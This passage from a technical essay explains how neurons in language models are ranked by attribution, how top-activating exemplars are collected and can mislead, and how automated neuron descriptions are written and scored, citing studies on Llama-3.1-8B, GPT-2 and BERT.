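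Shilov and colleagues found a real group with this kind of redundancy. Six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". With nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers switched off, the researchers removed members of the group and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 0.06 to 0.07 with any one removed. Removing the strongest neuron and one other raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Someone who switched off one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Attribution did better here because it ranked these neurons highly enough for the researchers to find the group.

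Some gradient errors change the order of a list because they affect only some neurons. Kramár and colleagues describe two. In the first, a neuron influences an attention step that already focuses almost entirely on one earlier token. A slight change in the neuron has almost no effect there, so the gradient is close to zero, but removing the neuron could shift the attention to other tokens. In the second, a neuron's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the list.

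Estimates can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between parts of a model. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the measured effects.

It is less clear how often this spoils a list of neurons, because much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a head in GPT-2 that had the seventh-largest true effect but was ranked 27th by attribution, so a display with 25 places would have left it out. The paper's correction removed 72 to 90 per cent of the error for heads, but only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons measured after their nonlinearity, as they are in neuron displays. Zhang and Wang think this is because the output responds almost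 linearly to such activations, which would mean that the plain gradient is already a fair guide. However, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that weak and strong ranking methods agreed about attention heads but disagreed about MLP blocks, where the neurons are. The method introduced in that paper learns a ranking by training on many pairs of prompts, so it suits the study of a whole task better than a display for a single question.

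A display can use attribution to shortlist neurons and then switch them off one by one. Kramár and colleagues recommend this check, which exposes neurons with inflated scores but can't find neurons missing from the shortlist. To look for those, they intervene on random batches of the remaining components. If the output hardly changes, the shortlist probably leaves out little that matters, although effects within a batch can cancel out.

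### Signs of a bad list

One warning sign is that the same neurons appear for every prompt. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the top five in their layer on more than 20 per cent of prompts. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their results by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. At least three neurons are on both lists: 4,786 in layer 2, 7,012 in layer 5 and 4,208 in layer 13. One team used the base model and the other used the chat version, but Meta made the chat version by training the base model further, so the neuron numbers correspond. An analyst can find such neurons by running a couple of dozen unrelated prompts before the one of interest and seeing which neurons keep appearing.

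A list is harder to judge when most of its neurons fire on commas, line breaks or the markers around a chat message. These neurons may rank highly because such tokens always produce large activations. But they may also store information about the preceding text, as Goodfire's punctuation features did. To check, the analyst can keep the punctuation and change the words before it. If a neuron's activation changes, it depends partly on those words.

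The list may also change when the analyst rewords the question. Most of the research on this concerns circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers select with scores like these. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rephrasing an input can substantially change the circuit, and that this is widespread. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that scores in GPT-2 Small varied from input to input even when the researchers measured each effect exactly instead of estimating it. Better estimates would therefore remove only part of the variation. The rest comes from the model, which may use different components for different wordings. An analyst who wants to explain a behaviour, and not just one answer, should run several paraphrases and count how often each neuron appears.

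### Filters that hide neurons

Many high-scoring neurons are uninformative to the analyst, so some displays hide them. Monitor does this with a classifier trained on about 1,000 hand labels marking whether a neuron is interesting. That is about one label for every 900 poles in the model, so the classifier has to apply a few people's judgement to neurons very different from those they saw.

A filter that relies on written descriptions can remove the neurons that produce an answer. Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. The negative pole of neuron 10,677 in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, and its average attribution was roughly 60 times as large for those sums. Yet its automated description is about the conjunction "and" before lists. Another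 neuron, which responds to sums ending in 6, has a similar description, so a filter that looks for descriptions related to addition would probably hide both.

Hiding a neuron that appears on every prompt is safer, but the neuron may still matter. When Shilov and colleagues tested whether a small group of neurons could preserve a prediction by itself, they left the always-active neurons switched on. A display should at least show how many neurons it has hidden and let the analyst bring them back.

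### Selecting neurons for a concept

Some methods start with a concept, such as a language or a stereotype, and look for neurons connected with it. The list is the same for every prompt, so a display still needs one of the rules above to show which of these neurons mattered for a particular answer.

The simplest methods use activations on labelled texts. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron and selects the neuron for a concept if sentences about that concept rank near the top. To find language-specific neurons, earlier methods compared how often a neuron was active in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activations, using 100,000 tokens per language, and selects the neurons whose ranges overlap least. This method can find a neuron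 that is active equally often in French and German but much more strongly in French.

These methods find neurons that respond to a concept, whether or not they affect the output. Arora and colleagues searched for their last-digit neurons using attribution instead of activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks language neurons by gradient times activation in 17 models, and repeats the ranking using the difference in activation between languages. An analyst can have more confidence in neurons that appear on both lists.

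In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) select neurons by the effect of switching them off. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT-2 Large, they ran 2,000 hateful sentences through the model and averaged its final-layer vectors into one concept vector. They fed this vector back into the model as if it were a single token, switched off each neuron in turn, and added up the changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons, so testing each one on every sentence would take almost 369 million runs. With the concept vector, one test per neuron is enough. One drawback is that the model never receives such an averaged vector in normal use. The score also skips all the layers after the neuron's own, so it misses neurons that affect the output through later layers.

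Kavuri and colleagues switched off the top ten neurons and measured the probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences. The average probability fell to about 5 in a million, compared with 0.007 when they switched off the ten neurons with the largest activations and 0.987 for those with the longest output vectors. A rival method that chooses neurons from one sentence at a time averaged 0.100. They conclude that neurons chosen from one sentence don't carry over to others, but their figures only partly support this. In one case, switching off the neurons that the rival method chose from one sentence lowered the probability of another sentence's last word to below one in a million. The 0.100 average is also about what they would get if one sentence were unaffected and the probabilities for the other nine fell to near zero.

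It is doubtful that the ten neurons are specific to hate speech. The correct words ended up less likely than under random guessing, which would give each token in GPT-2's vocabulary a probability of about 20 in a million. That could happen if the neurons were important for predicting any kind of text. The ten test sentences can't rule this out, because they were all hateful and came from the 2,000 used to build the concept vector.

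The experiment on gender is more convincing because it has a built-in comparison. Kavuri and colleagues looked for neurons that affected words such as "he" and "father" more than "she" and "mother", or the reverse, and then had the model identify the gender of people in short biographies. Switching off one "male" neuron reduced its accuracy for men from 98.4 to 69.2 per cent, and switching off 11 reduced it to 5.0 per cent. Accuracy for women rose from 95.1 to 99.2 per cent, so switching off these neurons did not simply disrupt the model. Switching off the "female" neurons had the opposite effect.

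Kavuri and colleagues also tested the neurons on 561 pairs of sentences about stereotypes in India. The model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3 per cent of pairs, and switching off one male and one female neuron reduced this to 50.6 per cent. A score near 50 per cent could mean that the model had lost its stereotypes or that it had become worse at telling the sentences apart.

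## Collecting the texts that make a neuron fire

A prompt view shows that a neuron was active or influential on one text. To find out what the neuron responds to in general, the analyst reads its exemplars, the excerpts that activated it most strongly. The exemplars depend on which texts someone ran through the model and which results the program kept.

### From a corpus to a set of exemplars

The procedure starts with a corpus, a large collection of texts. A program runs the model on the corpus and reads every neuron's activation on every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 95 million tokens would produce about 44 trillion activations, which is too many to store, so the program keeps a running list for each pole, for example of the 100 excerpts with the most extreme values so far. A new excerpt replaces the weakest one on the list if its value is more extreme. The program ranks each excerpt by its most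 extreme token, so a text with one strong firing can outrank a text with ten slightly weaker ones.

This list contains no weak or moderate activations, so the program has to collect those separately. It can estimate from a random sample of tokens where, say, the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent of activations begin, and then keep a random selection of excerpts from each band. The selection has to be random because taking the highest-ranked excerpts would favour the upper edge of each band.

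Choi and colleagues chose a corpus to suit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model first trained on web text. They combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They took the first 95 tokens of each conversation, including the standard 30-token header that precedes every Llama chat. They also drew random 65-token passages from FineWeb and put the same header in front, so the model processed each passage as if a user had typed it. These excerpts are too short to include the later turns of a long conversation, and a neuron that needs several paragraphs of context is unlikely to show its strongest activations on them.

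Keeping a separate list for each pole prevents the stronger pole from filling every place. Choi and colleagues also split the corpus into three equal parts, each with as many chat excerpts as web excerpts. They used the first part to write descriptions, the second to choose between them, and the third for a final comparison with a human expert. If four of the 15 exemplars in the first part happen to mention Tuesday, a description that includes "Tuesday" will fit that part well but have no advantage on the other two. However, all three parts come from the same mixture of chats and web pages, so a description can fit all of them and still fail on other kinds of text.

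*exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* ran the base version of Llama-3-8B on 128-token segments from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each neuron, it kept the 32 segments with the highest activation on the 96th token. Every exemplar therefore gives the reader 95 tokens of context before the firing and 32 after it, but a strong firing anywhere else in a segment doesn't count.

### How little the analyst sees

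In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top 0.001 per cent of a neuron's activations covers 100,000 tokens. An analyst who reads twenty excerpts from this top group sees about one in 5,000 of these activations and none of the rest.

Choi and colleagues probably scanned far fewer than 10 billion tokens, because they took only short excerpts from FineWeb. Transluce's guide to their public code, *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, gives an example command that covers one million excerpts. Without the repeated headers, that is at most 65 million tokens, and the top 0.001 per cent is about 650 tokens. The command keeps 100 excerpts per neuron, and the model that writes the descriptions receives 10 to 20 at a time. Even at this scale, collecting exemplars for the whole model takes about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, and the published exemplars fill 427 gigabytes.

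Scanning more text can find rarer triggers, but it makes the top excerpts less typical of the neuron. The top twenty excerpts represent about one token in 3 million when the scan covers 65 million tokens, and one in 500 million when it covers 10 billion. An analyst who wants to learn how a neuron usually behaves gains more from sampling weaker activations than from adding more text of the same kind.

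### One neuron on several corpora

The best-known warning about exemplars comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of BERT, an older language model from Google. For each sentence, the researchers took the final-layer vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron. These are not MLP neurons, and each has one value per sentence instead of one per token.

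The study used 624,712 sentences and passages from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other texts from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret, because its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In the novels, its top sentences were about characters handling things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. An analyst who had only one of these three corpora could have confidently described the neuron in a way that didn't fit the other two.

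To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences, with each set drawn from a single corpus. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 entries), and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. They noted any property that the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length, and marked the sentences that had it. Two people annotated each set.

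| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore real in the sense that people could see them without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. But they often changed with the corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit.

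Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell the four corpora apart from BERT's vectors with high accuracy, so the top sentences from each corpus came from different regions of the model's space. Choosing the corpus with the strongest activations would not always show what the neuron really means, because in 38 per cent of comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped, so neither corpus had clearly stronger activations.

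The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common theme, even if the direction doesn't represent that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by measuring whether the top sentences were as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours. The overlap was small, but higher for sets in which annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than for the others (0.010).

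The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

A few odd sentences also recurred across neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora questions supplied 48 per cent of all top-ten places. An analyst who sees the same excerpt on many neurons' pages should suspect that the excerpt is unusual. But the illusion persisted even when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 per cent of sentences.

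BERT's neurons did have some associations with words that held across corpora, but the top ten sentences were a poor way to find them. For each neuron, the researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for about a quarter of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9 per cent in all four. Chance alone would produce 1.7 per cent in one corpus and almost none in all four.

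Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, but its percentages may not apply to MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning single neurons with useful distinctions during training. The entries of BERT's final vector have no comparable function, which may be why they did no better than random directions. The annotators also saw only one value per sentence, so unlike users of a modern display, they couldn't see which words mattered. The first explanation is the most likely to carry over, because any corpus leaves out some kinds of text.

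Some units may barely fire in a given corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compared SAE features on four corpora. To get about 250 active features for each condition, the researchers had to sample 300 from the small model Pythia-160M but 2,000 from the larger Apertus-8B. At that rate, roughly seven in eight Apertus features never passed the activation threshold. The comparison between corpora used only features that were active in all four, which left out features whose triggers occur in just one. An empty or weak set of exemplars may mean that the corpus lacks texts that trigger the unit.

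### Firing below the exemplars

Even with a suitable corpus, the exemplars may come from the wrong part of a neuron's activation range. A prompt view may rank neurons by attribution, but exemplar collection uses activation alone. Suppose a neuron has an activation of only 2 on the analyst's prompt but ranks near the top of the list because its gradient is steep. If its exemplars all have activations between 9 and 10, the analyst will be reading texts on which the neuron was 4.5 to 5 times as active as it was on the prompt.

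Choi and colleagues found such neurons and acknowledge that their descriptions might not cover these weaker activations. They used the top activations because earlier work had found them informative, and left the lower ranges for later.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Exemplars from the top 0.001 per cent of activations cover only one three-thousandth of the range above the 97th percentile, so analysts who read only those exemplars could miss much of the influential activity.

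*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that it helps to sample beyond the top-activating texts. It compares three ways of choosing exemplars for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. A model wrote descriptions from the exemplars, and a test measured how well each description identified texts that activated the feature. Descriptions from randomly chosen activating texts scored 0.76, and those from texts spread across activation bands scored 0.74, compared with 0.66 for top texts only. Ten random texts (0.73) also did better than 60 top ones (0.68), so adding more top texts hardly closed the gap. Scores varied widely between features, so this average advantage may not hold for a particular feature.

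Analysts who sample bands usually define them by percentile, but percentiles work badly for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron has a maximum of 10 and rises above 1 on only one token in 10,000, its 99th percentile may be close to zero, and excerpts from that band will show mostly background noise. A band around half the maximum would show moderate firings, but one odd text can double the maximum and shift every band defined by it. Cammarata is wary of forcing one standard on all neurons and prefers to account for each neuron's range and how rarely it fires. In an investigation of one prompt, the most useful band is usually the one around the neuron's activation on that prompt.

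### The words after the firing

Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron also fires, less strongly, on texts about voyages in general and about steam engines and other technology of the period. Including texts from a middle band of activations would therefore broaden the description without making the neuron look incoherent.

The labelling tool missed this neuron's link with "boat" because it read only the words before each firing. A language model predicts a word before it appears, so a neuron that helps to predict "boat" may fire on the last words of "We tied up the", "She painted her brother's old" and "They capsized his". These invented fragments have no obvious topic in common until the reader sees that each continues with "boat". The later word can't have caused the firing, but it is a clue to what the model was predicting. This clue can mislead if the text continues unexpectedly, so it would be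 better for a display to also show the model's own most likely next words.

Cammarata writes that a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs almost always have some explanation of this kind. This is an impression from looking closely at examples, and the sceptic's case from BERT is evidence against it. A narrow corpus can make a neuron look simpler than it is. The neuron can also look less coherent than it is if the display hides the words that follow.

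### Prompts unlike the corpus

Goodfire's recent claims about interpretable neurons have revived the question of which texts researchers should use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice is crucial because interpretability is partly meant to anticipate problems. An explanation that works on familiar text may be useless for this. The post proposes tests on five kinds of text: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself; gibberish; "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour; texts given special emphasis in training, such as system prompts; and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

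The post reports no experiments, but some of its concerns apply to Choi and colleagues' procedure. Every excerpt in their corpus has the same header, so the exemplars can't show how a neuron responds to different system prompts. A jailbreak of several hundred words would lose most of its text because the excerpts stop after 65 tokens of content.

Tigges and colleagues had a model write new texts using only descriptions of neurons, and these texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. The descriptions had therefore captured something that held beyond the original exemplars. But this test only checks whether the described trigger activates the neuron, which could also respond to a jailbreak that nobody had described. In another test, a model used descriptions to predict firing with 95 per cent accuracy. That test compared activating passages with random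 text, so it doesn't establish how well the descriptions would work on unusual prompts.

The choice of tokens can also affect results within a single corpus. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router assigns each token to a group of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that these neurons look unusually selective if one counts only the tokens the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and cautions that that model's router depends much less on what the token is.

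All this supports the narrower part of the post's argument, that good results on ordinary text don't establish how a description will do on jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that descriptions fail there. Some of the five kinds of text also matter more than others. An auditor has good reason to care whether a description is still accurate on jailbreaks and system prompts, but a strange activation on gibberish may have little bearing on how people use the model.

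### Checking a set of exemplars

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using more than one dataset, and the second corpus should differ from the first in a way that matters for the investigation. If the exemplars came from web pages, the analyst might use chats, code or a few hundred prompts like the one under study. The results are best kept separate, because a single pooled list can leave out every text from the corpus with weaker activations. If the results from both corpora suggest the same trigger, the description is better supported. If they suggest different triggers, the analyst should compare the activation levels. A second theme that activates the neuron only a tenth as strongly as the first may just be a weaker response, but if both themes activate it about equally, the neuron needs a broader description or more than one.

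The next step is to read ten or so randomly chosen excerpts from a middle band of activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in an image model that responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones. The top images alone would have given an incomplete description. When the subject changes like this, a description based on the top exemplars is unreliable for a prompt on which the neuron fires moderately.

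If some excerpts still don't fit, the analyst can reveal the next twenty or so tokens of each, along with the model's predictions where the neuron fires. If the excerpts continue with the same word or kind of word, the neuron may be helping to predict it. Common words such as "the" will recur in any set, so the analyst should also look at the same number of continuations from random excerpts.

Finally, the analyst can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the description to label the excerpts. The analyst should mix the neuron's exemplars with sets of random excerpts and hide which are which, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. If the colleague finds patterns in the random sets almost as often as in the exemplars, the analyst should put little trust in the original pattern. Two colleagues are better than one, because the BERT annotators differed so much. The analyst still needs the second corpus,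 because blind annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions 82 per cent of the time and would probably have agreed that neuron 221 was about songs.

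## Putting a neuron into words and scoring the description

A person or a language model usually writes a neuron's description, such as "days of the week", from the neuron's exemplars. The writer has to guess a general rule from a few dozen excerpts at most. Researchers usually test the guess by measuring how well someone who has only the description can predict the neuron's activations on other texts.

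### Explain, simulate and score

OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, when it described GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of 48 layers. Nick Cammarata came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the explaining step of OpenAI's method. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and picked the five that contained a given neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a description of the neuron.

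In the simulation step, GPT-4 received only the description and new excerpts, and estimated the activation on each token. It gave a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction was the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 70 per cent for 8 and 30 per cent for 3 gave a prediction of 6.5.

A program then calculated the simulation score, which is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

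score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²).

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. In the invented example below, a simulator uses two different descriptions of a neuron to predict its activations on the sentence "We meet on Tuesday at noon".

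| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noon | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Average** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score** | | 0.91 | 0.58 |

For "days of the week", the products in the numerator add up to 66, and the squares in the denominator add up to 80 and 66. The score is therefore 66 / √(80 × 66), or 0.91. "Tuesday" alone contributes 8 × 7 = 56 of the 66, so a description can score well by fitting a few strong activations. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, since halving them all would leave the score unchanged.

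The program pools the tokens from several excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that random excerpts alone often sample a neuron's activations poorly, because most neurons fire rarely. OpenAI therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

Most of the descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but considered most of them uninteresting. Scores generally fell with depth. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were in the first few layers, with a peak in the second. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, and add that scores fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models.

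A neuron may score low because the description is wrong, because the simulator misapplied a good description, or because the neuron has no simple description. To test the explainer separately, OpenAI created 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns whose correct descriptions are known. It also searched layer 10 for directions, or weighted mixtures of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 per cent of single neurons. This suggests that single neurons are not the easiest units to describe, although the comparison favours the directions because the search adjusted them to raise the score.

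OpenAI also tried a more direct test, called ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs. The score is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same, and 0 if they change as much as they do when the neuron's activation is set to its average on every token. This test gives more weight to activations that affect the output. OpenAI mostly used the correlation because it took much less compute and usually agreed with ablation scoring.

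Lee and colleagues later changed the prompt because they thought a list of tokens and numbers was hard to read. They gave the explainer the ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the difference was negligible (0.121 and 0.124), so the format seems to matter mainly for weaker explainers.

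Five of the authors on Lee and colleagues' paper also rated descriptions of 48 neurons from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's descriptions averaged about 4.4 with either format. Yet for neurons chosen by the same rule, its descriptions had simulation scores of only about 0.23. The weaker simulator (a version of GPT-3.5) may partly explain the low scores, but an analyst should expect a description to look convincing beside its exemplars even if it predicts the neuron's activations poorly.

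The description also depends on the explainer model. For one neuron in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows two descriptions written with OpenAI's original prompt format. GPT-4-turbo's description is about names of people and places, and GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player and repeated numerals.

### Choosing the best of many descriptions

Choi and colleagues adapted the procedure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2024. Their main change was to write many candidate descriptions for each pole of a neuron and keep the one with the highest simulation score. They gave the explainer ordinary text with double curly brackets around the strongly activating tokens. Each candidate came from a different selection of exemplars and one randomly chosen neuron puzzle as a worked example, which made the candidates more varied.

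The positive pole of neuron 8,883 in layer 31 shows why it is useful to generate and score several descriptions. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and passages in Russian and Italian, which have no common subject. Of five candidate descriptions, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The other three scored 0.28 or less, so a single attempt would probably have produced a bad description.

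Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator that predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. Training it required good descriptions, but finding those required a simulator, so they worked in two rounds. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidates for about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained the final simulator on those.

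Choi and colleagues also used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The original explainer, GPT-4o-mini, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons. They kept the best candidate for each pole and trained a new copy of GPT-4o-mini to write similar descriptions. The best of 50 descriptions from the new explainer scored as well as the best of about 150 from the original.

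For the published database, the new explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions per pole. Generating the descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, a total of about $0.046 per neuron. At that price, an analyst could describe every neuron in one layer of the model for about $660.

The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in GPT-2 XL the scores had fallen steadily with depth. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The average for such a layer is a poor guide to any particular neuron's score, so a display should show the score next to each description.

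Choi and colleagues compared their automated descriptions with a human expert's for one pole of each of 100 random neurons. Because the fine-tuned simulator might score automated descriptions too highly, they repeated the comparison using a larger Llama model that had no special training for the task.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons with a higher automated score |
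|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences are statistically significant. They are good evidence that the automated descriptions can replace those of a skilled person, at far lower cost, for predicting activations on this kind of text. However, the automated method chose the best of 25 candidates for each neuron, whereas the expert tried about three, so the comparison doesn't show that the model writes a better description in one attempt. The comparison also included only one expert, though that person scored best of the four whom Choi and colleagues tried.

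A description can score higher without helping a reader understand the neuron better. For a neuron that responds to terms from reinforcement learning, the automated description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. Both name the subject and list typical words, so an analyst would learn much the same from either. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that people wouldn't recognise, and so give higher scores to descriptions that are less clear to a human reader.

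Even the better average correlation, 0.61, means that the predictions account for only about 37 per cent of the variation in activations (0.61² = 0.37) across the test excerpts, most of which activated the neuron strongly.

### Why high-scoring descriptions can be wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a different test to OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions, using 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They reasoned that if a description is correct, the neuron should fire on all inputs that fit it and on no others.

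To look for inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the description and put each into a sentence. To look for inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and removed ambiguous or incorrect ones.

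| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of inputs covered by the description on which the neuron fired | 0.64 |
| Recall | Share of inputs on which the neuron fired that the description covered | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.56 |

Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions contained information. But they missed half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. A neuron described as "color-related words" fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery, but not on "magenta".

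This test may be too strict, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A description that correctly predicted a neuron's strong activations would score lower for every weak one it did not cover. Weak activations can matter on a particular prompt, though, so the results are still a reason for caution when using a description to explain a weak activation.

The F1 results had almost no relationship with OpenAI's scores (a correlation of −0.1). This is partly because all 300 scores were high, which left little room for a correlation. Huang and colleagues also point to the small number of test excerpts. OpenAI's score came from ten, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". The score will expose this mistake only if "2001" appears in the test. If one excerpt in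 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. The description would usually get a perfect score, even though the neuron ignores half of what it covers. "2001" could also appear in one of the top excerpts, but these are more likely to contain whatever activates the neuron most.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the information about the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran such experiments on tasks involving numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, changing anywhere up to all the neurons in a layer at once.

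When Huang and colleagues chose which neurons to change by the scores of the matching descriptions, the answers changed about as often as when they chose neurons at random. Only descriptions about numbers did better than chance. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test inputs worked much better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

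These results matter most to an analyst who wants to use descriptions to choose neurons to edit. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's descriptions as such, because OpenAI wrote those descriptions to explain what makes a neuron fire. A neuron may respond to years even if the model doesn't get the year in its answer from that neuron, or several neurons may carry the same information. Arora and colleagues used attribution, not descriptions, to find the neurons with which they controlled verb agreement.

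Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of those in OpenAI's dataset contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this covers all Italian food, only the ingredients of pizza, or both. Descriptions also commonly give a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one, which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on the rest of the general category.

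### Rare firings and false alarms

A test can also make a description look better than it is by including far more activating texts than a reader would normally meet. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000. A judge, who may be a person or a model, reads passages and uses the description to say whether the neuron will fire. The judge recognises 95 per cent of the passages on which it does, and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the results would be:

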